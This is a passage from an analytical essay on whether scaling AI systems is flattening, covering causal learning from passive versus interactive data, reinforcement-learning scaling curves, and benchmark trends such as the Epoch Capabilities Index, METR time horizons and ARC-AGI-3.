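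The agent learns nothing from this about whether a drug lowers blood pressure. It might carry over the method of reproducing a fault, changing one thing and then changing it back, but that method fits medicine poorly. Patients get better or worse on their own, and stopping a treatment does not return them to where they started. Medical researchers therefore compare groups of patients and assign the treatment at random, which an agent has little reason to practise on programs that behave the same way every time. A physics simulator would bring the agent closer to the subject, but the agent would discover only the equations that programmers had put in.

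If the fix passes its tests during training, reinforcement learning makes every step in the episode more likely, including the useless change to the cache, because the reward doesn't identify which edit mattered. Useless steps turn up in failures as well as successes, so training should eventually favor useful steps over them, but this takes many attempts.

### Two arguments against learning from text

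David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the broadest case for active training. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that systems trained on human data cannot go far beyond what people already know, so experience must become the main source of learning. They want agents to learn over months or years from rewards that come from the environment, such as a person's heart rate. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, while a rater who only reads the recipe has to guess whether it is good.

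Silver and Sutton also worry that a system trained to imitate human reasoning may inherit human mistakes. If it had imitated the reasoning of 5,000 years ago, it might have explained physical events by spirits, and it would have had to test that idea against the world to find out it was wrong. Pearl's hospital example raises the same problem, because the model in it receives people's theories without the data to check them.

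One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. The example is impressive, but mathematics allows unlimited attempts and exact checking, while rewards from ordinary life are harder to interpret. If a health agent recommends exercise mainly after a good night's sleep, and good sleep lowers the heart rate, exercise will look more effective at lowering it than it is. The agent can correct for this if it has recorded how the person slept, or avoid the problem by sometimes choosing its advice at random.

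Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, agrees that language models will not reach human-level intelligence but proposes a different remedy. He wants systems to learn a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop, mainly from video and other sensory data. They would predict an abstract summary of what comes next, ignoring details such as the exact movement of leaves, and plan by comparing the predicted results of possible actions. LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 to pursue this approach at his own company.

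Video is passive data, so LeCun's proposal does not meet Mitchell's condition at the stage where most of the learning happens. For example, V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta released in 2025, learned first from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of recorded robot movements. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects. The robot recordings were also passive data for the system, but they paired each action with its result. As with written reports of experiments, a small amount of data about interventions added something that far more video had not.

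### New abilities or better use of old ones

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to use abilities it gained in pretraining. If they are right, a critic could say the system's abilities still come from passive data.

Researchers test this by letting a model try each problem many times. Pass@N is the share of problems it solves at least once in N attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is

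1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, rises from 25.5% to 45%. But pass@1024, the average chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The trained model is more reliable but solves fewer kinds of problem.

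Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, looked for this pattern in two open models with 12 and 14 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics problems. Training usually raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024, especially in mathematics, in agreement with a 2025 study by Yang Yue and colleagues. One exception was BoxNet, a task at which the pretrained 14-billion-parameter model rarely succeeded. Training raised its Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Mingjie Liu and colleagues had also reported in 2025 that long training could widen the range of problems a model solves.

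Cheng and colleagues then compared the strategies in the larger model's answers before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 answers from each version to each of 240 questions. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a faster binary search.

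Sixteen answers are too few to establish that a strategy is new. If the original model used a strategy 2% of the time, it would have a 72% chance of not using it in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that shifting probability among existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems solved.

The evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing strategies, at least in short training runs on models of this size. But the distinction between selecting an existing strategy and learning a new one matters little when the strategy's original probability is tiny. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, including proofs that it would not produce in a billion years of sampling. If training makes such a proof likely, it has added something useful, even if the proof was always possible. The distinction also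 matters less for an agent that experiments while it works, because its results were never in its pretraining data.

### How reinforcement learning scales

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how a model's success rate rises with compute in reinforcement learning. They fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Pretraining loss also approaches a limit, set by the unpredictability of text, but the ceiling here depends on the model and the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

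Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. A much larger model had a higher performance ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The researchers tested their forecasts on held-out mathematics and code problems of the same kind as the training problems. They didn't test agents that interact with an environment over many steps, which they left to future work.

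The log-linear rise in scores that Amodei claims is hard to distinguish from this curve until late in training. Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Success rate on the saturating curve | Log-linear forecast from the first three points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 57.3% | 57.3% |
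| 100,000 | 59.7% | 69.5% |

Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem with real models. The log-linear formula and the saturating curve both fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while a run on mathematics and code levelled off on several tests, as the saturating curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and less so for coding and planning. Meta also reported log-linear gains in training scores for its 2026 model Muse Spark, but those gains could still level off with further training.

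Ord objects that a model can learn little from each attempt. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that a token of pretraining text supplies about 3 bits of information for most of training. A pass-or-fail result supplies at most 1 bit, and only if the model had an even chance of passing. At a 1% success rate, it supplies 0.08 bits on average. The model therefore receives at most 0.0001 bits per token from a 10,000-token attempt, and at most 0.000001 from a million-token attempt. Ord suspects that systems trained this way will excel at the tasks their developers chose but gain fewer unplanned abilities than pretrained models did.

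Ord himself lists reasons for caution. Partial credit could supply more information, and a bit about whether a method works may be worth more than a bit about someone's choice of words. The second point matters especially for causal knowledge. In the two-variable example, the results of twenty trials contain at most 20 bits, yet they nearly settle a question that any number of observed pairs would leave open. An agent also reads the output of every command it runs, which can give it far more information than the final reward does.

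In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning. Letting a model reason for 100 times longer raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%, so a rise from 20% to 80% would have needed about 10,000 times more. Ord combines this with other estimates to suggest that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Early increases were feasible because developers started with so little. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a further tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

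Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this argument but calls the data thin, since Ord read slopes from a few points on charts whose axes lacked absolute numbers. Better methods can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as steeply as an older one, although at much smaller scale. Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning has made possible some tasks that no amount of extra reasoning time had allowed. Low information per token cannot by itself explain poor returns, because if learning were always 10,000 times less efficient, the curve would move to the right without getting flatter.

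### Training on simulated causes

Developers could use reinforcement learning to train causal reasoning directly. Astorga and colleagues had language models build artificial causal systems of up to ten variables, adding one variable at a time, and gave most of the variables meaningless four-letter names. A small model then answered questions about interventions and counterfactuals in these systems. A program ran each system to find the right answer, and the researchers trained the small model further on its own correct solutions, moving from small systems to larger ones.

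| Model | Meaningless variables | Medical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| The same model after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The model's training included no medical systems, so its improvement on medical questions shows some transfer. It also improved on systems described in ordinary language and on test problems from other sources. More training questions brought further gains, with no plateau in the range Astorga and colleagues studied. A 7-billion-parameter model gained about as much from systems it had generated itself as from those GPT-5 had built. However, a slightly larger model from the next Qwen generation did better on the medical questions without any of this training.

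The task also leaves out discovering causal structure. The model receives the complete causal system and learns to work through its consequences. A model that could run code would have little need for this skill when the system is already a program.

The experiments in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* come closer to what Mitchell asked for. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters proposes four interventions at a time on a simulated system, and training favours the proposal that most helps a separate program learn the system's equations. On systems with five variables, the program's median error was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method of choosing experiments. Without being told to, the model learned to concentrate almost all its interventions on the causes of variables that have several causes, where experiments are most needed.

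Here too, the causal graph was known in advance and only the equations were missing. The method also runs all four proposed experiments to choose one. This is easy in a simulator, but a laboratory would have to pay for each experiment.

### Discovering the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires a system to find the rules for itself. Each environment is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid with at least six levels. The player has up to five keys and can also select a cell or undo a move. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the test, the player receives no instructions and has to work out from the results of its actions what each one does and what counts as winning. The games contain no words or familiar symbols, and their designers tried not to make them resemble existing games.

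The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so a system that tries everything at random scores badly. People could solve all the environments.

| When | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, as later rescored | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

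A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and compresses long sessions, so the model can reuse earlier work. The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing developers, and the 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do with access to its earlier experiments.

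Memory made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game after OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compression. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from losing track of results rather than from an inability to learn from them.

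ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. These rules are close to what Pearl says a learner needs, a model of the environment that it can consult before acting. Older models' scores on CausaLab and CausalGame had seemed to support the view that systems built on text prediction are inherently poor experimenters. Astra's result weakens that case.

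The games are much easier to investigate than most of nature. Nothing changes between turns unless the player acts, so the player can usually attribute a change to its last move. If a game has no randomness, the player can use the undo key to compare two actions from the same position. The designers also made the first level of each game easy, to introduce its basic mechanics. CausalGame had hidden causes, chance failures and misleading records, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that Astra would cope with these. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) similarly treats the test as a way to examine how systems revise their beliefs during interaction, not as a definition of reasoning.

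Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the tests nor the numbering. A developer could generate a huge number of new games and train a model on them with reinforcement learning. The model would still have to discover each new game's rules, but its skill might not extend far beyond games of that kind.

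The scores do not measure how much each stage of training contributed. The ARC Prize paper reports that language models without extra reasoning at test time still did poorly on the first ARC test in March 2026, which suggests pretraining alone was not enough.

### What the critics asked for

A system that learns to debug programs or play unfamiliar games meets Mitchell's condition, since he allowed for software that acts in simulated environments. If such systems became generally intelligent, they would support his prediction. They would refute only the further claim that the industry's systems cannot become generally intelligent because they are passive, and developers no longer build them that way.

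The first premise of Pearl's theorem-based argument fails for systems trained by acting, because scaling gives them more interventions as well as more observations. The theorem still applies to whatever an agent cannot change. An agent that has run a billion programs has no experimental evidence about a protein that nobody has tested, so it must rely on what people have written or on causal assumptions.

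Active training is also a concession by those who expected larger networks and more text to be enough. Amodei concedes less, because his list of ingredients always included a training objective that a system could keep improving at, and reinforcement learning provides one.

Acting outside a computer is much slower. An agent can rerun a short program thousands of times in a day, but a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however much compute the agent has. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to mathematics and code, where checking an answer takes almost no time or money, so their formula has no term for the cost or duration of an experiment.

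## Whether returns to scale are flattening

People who say that scaling has hit a wall may mean that loss no longer falls as the law predicts, that measured ability is rising more slowly than before, or that each further gain costs more. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, loss could keep falling as predicted while new abilities fall short of expectations, and test scores could keep rising while fewer companies can afford the next gain. The law already implies diminishing returns, so a higher cost per gain is not in itself a sign of flattening.

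### The reports of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg similarly reported that a new version of Gemini had fallen short of Google's internal hopes and that Anthropic had delayed its largest Claude 3.5 model. Sutskever told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on social media that there was no wall.

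None of these reports gave a loss figure. They described disappointment with the models' abilities, relative to expectations the companies had never published. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In a recorded discussion that April, the researchers who built it said it had followed the usual pattern, in which loss falls predictably and lower loss brings broader ability.

Outsiders cannot check whether returns to scale are flattening, because the leading developers do not publish the final losses of their largest models. The best public evidence is the Delphi forecast, which was accurate to within 0.2% but stopped at 25 billion parameters. No public result shows whether the scaling law holds for the largest models.

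### How much text is left

In a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, Sutskever warned that data would not keep up with growing computing power, because there is only one internet. He compared its text to fossil fuel and said that the field had reached "peak data".

In *Will we run out of data?*, revised in 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate adjusts for the quality of the text and the value of repeating it. If developers kept increasing their datasets at the same rate, that stock would run out between 2026 and 2032.

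The largest training run this stock can support depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations by the rule C = 6ND. A smaller model trained on 200 tokens per parameter would use all the text in 2.7 × 10^27 operations, only about five times what Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025.

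In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the data term is 0.032 for 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3. Using all the remaining text, for a total of 300 trillion tokens, would reduce the term to 0.011 and so lower the loss by about 0.02. An infinite supply would lower it by only another 0.01. This extrapolates the formula to 600 times the largest training set used to fit it, and a small change in average loss can include a large change on a few important tokens. Still, it suggests that even well before the supply runs out, adding ordinary web text lowers average loss only slightly.

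### What developers did about pretraining

OpenAI responded by shifting compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had found that extra reinforcement learning improved a model more than the same amount of compute used for pretraining. It did not have time to scale up reinforcement learning on a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it used a smaller one. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, once reinforcement learning had become large enough to compete with pretraining for resources.

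On that account, pretraining had become the less effective way to spend money on a model in 2025, but it could still have been producing gains at the rate the law predicts. Google soon claimed that it was. When Gemini 3 was released in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining and better later training, and said that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, likewise credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Both companies were advertising a product, and neither said how much of the gain came from pretraining.

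### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly. To get around this, Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025. It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and gives a score to any model that has results on at least four of them. The method assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, so that the expected result is

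score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160 and 170 would score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The gains would be 38, 38 and then 10 percentage points, so someone who followed only this benchmark might conclude that progress was levelling off, although capability had risen by ten points each time. The index avoids this problem by relying on harder benchmarks as scores on the easier ones approach 100%.

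The index's scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others, and older scores can move by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates the index. GPT-4, for example, has 125.8 in one edition and 126.2 in another. Whether a trend looks straight on this scale also depends on the S-shaped curve that the method assumes, and a different curve could bend the same results up or down.

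On this measure, progress has been fast and fairly even. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and another to the reasoning models that set records from September 2024 onwards. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. Reasoning models are trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. An older Epoch AI analysis treated all models as one series and found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024.

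The trend line for reasoning models has held up in one small test. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026 and then extended it. For 3 September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the extended line predicted a score of 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 167. In the weeks before that release, progress would have seemed to stall, because no new model had beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 reached on 9 June, while the trend line had risen by three points. But only a few releases set records each year, so one summer without a new record is weak evidence of a stall.

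The extended line gives a score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with an interval from 164.5 to 174. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models in its title led the index when it was written. Unless a refit has changed the scale, both must have scored at least as high as Astra's 167, so their scores are not below the interval.

### METR's time horizon

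METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives time horizons measured on more than a hundred software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is a human expert's time on the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long as h, so a 50% horizon of 12 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 3 hours. Both horizons are measured in the expert's time, and the model may finish much sooner.

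| Model | Date | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 142 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | – | At least 16 hours |
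| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The horizon had doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since the start of 2024. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and the doubling time was about four months in later estimates. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd compared Claude Opus 4.6 with the trend since 2024. Its horizon was slightly above the trend at 50% success, but on the trend or slightly below it at 80%, so the length of tasks that the newest models can complete half the time may have been growing faster than the length they can complete reliably.

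METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks that the model fails, and the best models now fail few. For example, if two models had b equal to 1 and horizons of 16 and 32 hours, they would be expected to pass 16 and about 18, respectively, of 20 four-hour tasks. A doubling of the horizon, which takes four months at the recent rate, would therefore depend on two tasks, and luck or a scoring flaw could easily change those results. METR could give only a lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon. The series therefore gives no good evidence of either flattening or acceleration after the spring of 2026.

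### Mathematics, cyberattacks and office work

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, can also measure little further progress, because scores are now close to the maximum. The best model scored about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, and OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts, describes a correction made between those dates. It affected 42% of the problems across all four tiers and generally raised scores, but left the ranking of models much the same. Corrections can account for only part of a rise that large.

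The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks they can complete. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, and by May 2026 the newest models were ahead of that trend.

A program can check results in software, mathematics and hacking, which makes these tasks easy to score and to train on. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures, including the index, METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score, and warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to check. Because the measures share so many kinds of task, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be.

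Evidence from ordinary work is less favourable. Hong gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff had needed to do. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's data as showing that its models' test scores had risen while the length of real research tasks they could complete had stayed flat. One employer's tasks and one company's internal measurements cannot settle whether returns to scale are flattening, but they do show that an index can rise steadily with little visible progress on some of the work that definitions of general intelligence include.

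### A possible acceleration at Anthropic

METR also looked for a change of pace inside one company, Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. The team studied results for released and unreleased models and data on computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about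 80% of the speed-up.

Lorica notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a press report in Spanish, adds METR's own reservations that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

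Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. It then reached 162.5 in June 2026, or 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic released nothing with a higher score over the next twelve weeks, so the rate measured to the end of August was only 1.3 times the earlier one.

The case for a larger acceleration therefore rests on models that outsiders have not seen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative.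 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of the conclusions matched his own. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

Even a confirmed acceleration would not show that returns to scale have risen. If AI tools help researchers find better training methods, the index can rise faster while the return to compute alone stays the same or falls.

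### What each step costs

If the index rises 15 points a year and developers multiply their training compute by five each year, roughly the rate of recent years, the return to compute is about 21 points for each tenfold increase. This is 15 divided by log₁₀ 5, which is about 0.70.

That estimate attributes all the improvement to compute, including the part that came from better algorithms. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary, but many put it at between three and six times a year, meaning that developers can reach the same result with a third to a sixth of the compute they needed the year before. Counting those gains as extra compute gives a much lower return to compute.

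| Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Index points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5 times | 21 |
| 3 times | 15 times | 13 |
| 6 times | 30 times | 10 |

This calculation is rough because the fivefold growth is an assumption. Developers do not publish the training compute of closed models released in 2026. Epoch AI separates the contributions of compute and software by comparing models' scores with their training compute, and it cannot do this well without the compute figures. An average can also mislead. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute.

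The calculation does show how quickly compute requirements grow even when returns to scale are constant. Three more years at this pace would add 45 points and require 125 times as much compute. If developers could only double their compute each year, with algorithmic progress unchanged, the index would rise by 10 or 11 points a year instead of 15. This would look like flattening on a chart, even though the same proportional increase in effective compute would still add as many points as before.

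Something like this may happen soon. According to Backlist, Epoch AI expected no data centre to have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and capacity to return to trend around the end of that year. Companies can still train for longer or across several sites, so the largest training runs could keep growing in the meantime.

In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had been falling by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. Running the best current models on those benchmarks had nonetheless become more expensive, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

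Recent releases suggest that even this can reverse for a time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. These results concern using the models, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it cost to train them.

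### Which method produced the gains

Since late 2024, developers have improved pretraining and reinforcement learning while also increasing the time models spend reasoning. A total gain of 14 points a year could include 6 points from pretraining or only 1, with everything else supplying the rest, and the trend line would look the same. Anyone who cites that line as proof that larger pretraining runs are still worthwhile is assuming that pretraining's share is closer to 6 points.

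GPT-4.5 comes closest to testing pretraining alone. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote at its release that each increase of 0.5 in OpenAI's version numbers had meant roughly ten times as much pretraining compute. The index rose by 11 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If training methods also improved threefold in each of the two years between them, effective compute grew about 90-fold, and the index rose about 6 points per tenfold increase. That is about half the 10 to 13 points calculated for all methods together.

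GPT-4.5 did well, however, for a model without trained reasoning. It scored 137.6, two points above Epoch AI's line for such models, although that line includes GPT-4.5 itself. It seemed disappointing partly because of its competitors. OpenAI's own o3-mini, a small reasoning model released four weeks earlier, scored 141.5, and OpenAI charged developers 34 times as much per token of output for GPT-4.5 as for o3-mini. The press reports of 2024 were thus compatible with steady returns from pretraining, at a time when training models to reason had begun to offer much higher returns.

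Comparing two DeepSeek models isolates the effect of the newer method more cleanly. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 133.1. DeepSeek-R1, built from it a month later, mainly by reinforcement learning, scored 139.7. That gain of 6.6 points is more than the trend line for models without trained reasoning rises in a year. The extra compute was small, since reinforcement learning for R1's forerunner, R1-Zero, had used under 4% as much compute as pretraining.

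*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* separates the methods another way, by testing models on 43 benchmarks without chain of thought (CoT), the working that a model writes out before its answer. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 answers half of the questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019, far more slowly than METR's.

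The two horizons come from different tasks, so their lengths are not directly comparable. Models that answer without written reasoning have also been trained with reinforcement learning, which may have improved their immediate answers. Even so, the steady yearly doubling is some evidence that models are still improving at tasks they do without written reasoning. It also suggests that much of the recent speed-up came from letting models reason in writing and use tools.

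If so, the faster pace may not last. Matheus Popst argues in a comment on the Alignment Forum that companies have been scaling up new and expensive methods from a very low base, which gives a temporary boost. He also points out that the index accelerated at least 18 months before AI coding tools were helping researchers much, so those tools cannot explain the change in 2024. Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 for a related reason, since reinforcement learning has now grown too large to multiply cheaply. METR, by contrast, saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months. Infobae reports that METR changed its view of such obstacles several times during its assessment and had little confidence in this conclusion.

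Developers could largely settle the question by publishing each model's scores at the end of pretraining and again after each later stage. They already have these scores or could easily measure them. Without them, outsiders can conclude at most that the combination of methods is still improving performance at about the earlier rate on tasks with checkable answers.

### What a slowdown would say about causal knowledge

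A flattening of the index would be poor evidence for Pearl's position, though his supporters might take it as confirmation. In the two-variable example, a model can reach the lowest possible loss without information about whether X causes Y. The argument about passive data therefore gives no reason to expect a bend in the loss curve or a stall on benchmarks whose answers people already know.

Continued gains on benchmarks do not refute the argument that passive data lack causal information, because most benchmarks test knowledge and methods that already exist in writing, and the models that have set records since 2024 learned partly by acting. Other causes of a slowdown would produce different evidence.

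| What has run short | What researchers would see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| New text | Loss falls more slowly than the law for fresh text predicts, as developers repeat old text | New text, or methods that learn more from the same text |
| Money or electricity | Each run matches its forecast, but larger runs come later | More chips and power |
| Ways to check answers | Progress continues in mathematics and code but slows in work that is hard to grade | Better graders |
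| Causal information | Loss matches its forecast, but models fail on interventions that nobody has recorded | Experiments, or correct causal assumptions |

A shortage of ways to check answers would explain the weak results on Epoch AI's office tasks at least as well as a shortage of causal information would. A model might also fail such a task because it lacks background that every employee has. The tests of causal discovery address the argument about causal information more directly, but the models in those tests could intervene, and they often chose or interpreted their experiments badly.

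A direct test would start with identical copies of a model that have the same evidence about an unfamiliar system. One copy would then receive a million more observations, another would receive records of twenty well-chosen interventions, and a third would receive no new evidence but much more time to reason. If only the interventions helped, the model probably failed because it lacked causal information. If more time to reason helped as much as the interventions, the original evidence was sufficient and the model had failed to use it.

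## How the forecasts of each side have fared

Nobody can score a forecast of general intelligence until its date arrives, but people on both sides have made smaller claims that have already come true or failed. To score these fairly, we need to know when each claim was made and what outcome would have counted against it, but several of the best-known claims are compatible with any outcome.

### Aschenbrenner's dates

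In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, summarised Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI as AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that makes the argument, Aschenbrenner assumed that compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2, which together would multiply effective compute by ten every year. He likened the jump he expected to that from a preschooler to a smart high-school student.

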